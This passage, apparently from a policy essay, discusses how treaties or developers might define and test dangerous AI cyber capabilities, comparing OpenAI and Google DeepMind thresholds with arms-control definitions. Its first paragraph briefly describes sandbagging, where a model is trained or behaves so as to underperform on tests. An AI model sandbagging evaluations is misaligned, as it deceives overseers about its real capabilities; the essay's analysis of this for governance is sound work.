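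The critics are right that the dispute moves, but a company can handle the new dispute more easily than the old one. A cautious company can choose a demanding test, add a safety margin and accept some false alarms. The same discretion would be dangerous in an agreement between rivals, since each state would prefer the test that its own models fail. A state could even train a model to do badly on purpose. OpenAI already worries about "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. Its remedies are to find better ways to draw out the model's abilities or to assume a conservative upper bound.

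A foreign inspector would also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, like the one OpenAI uses in its own tests. Governments are unlikely to give a rival even brief, unrestricted access to their best hacking system. Vaynman and Volpe describe this dilemma.

If the parties did agree on a test, they could cap the number of models that pass it, much as the European treaty capped vehicles that met its definition of a tank. A treaty might allow each state two models at the Critical level, for example. The unit would then be the model, and the parties would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of one of those two counted as a third.

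### Dangerous abilities and harmful effects

People who define cyber weapons by their effects have a similar problem. Boothby's test, for instance, could give different answers for different pumps. Among the developers' policies, Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to a definition by effects, because it refers to the harm a model would add and leaves open which skills would cause it. OpenAI's thresholds are more like a definition by technical features, since they describe tasks that a tester can set.

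A list of tasks is easier to test than a prediction of harm, but the tasks can be only loosely connected to the harm. OpenAI's safety policy counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its legal document includes among severe harms a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet the cyber thresholds in the two documents have almost the same wording. Either the tasks are a poor guide to the amount of harm, or OpenAI thinks that a model able to perform them could cause harm on both scales.

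Herr and Rosenzweig objected that definitions based on effects identify a weapon only after somebody has used it. AI developers have an advantage over arms inspectors here because they can try a general-purpose model on thousands of practice targets before releasing it, whereas a proper test of a payload built for one uranium plant requires a copy of that plant. But real-world harm also depends on who gets access to the model, what other tools they have and how quickly defenders repair their systems, so two models that reach the same threshold can pose very different dangers. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release and the strength of its safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
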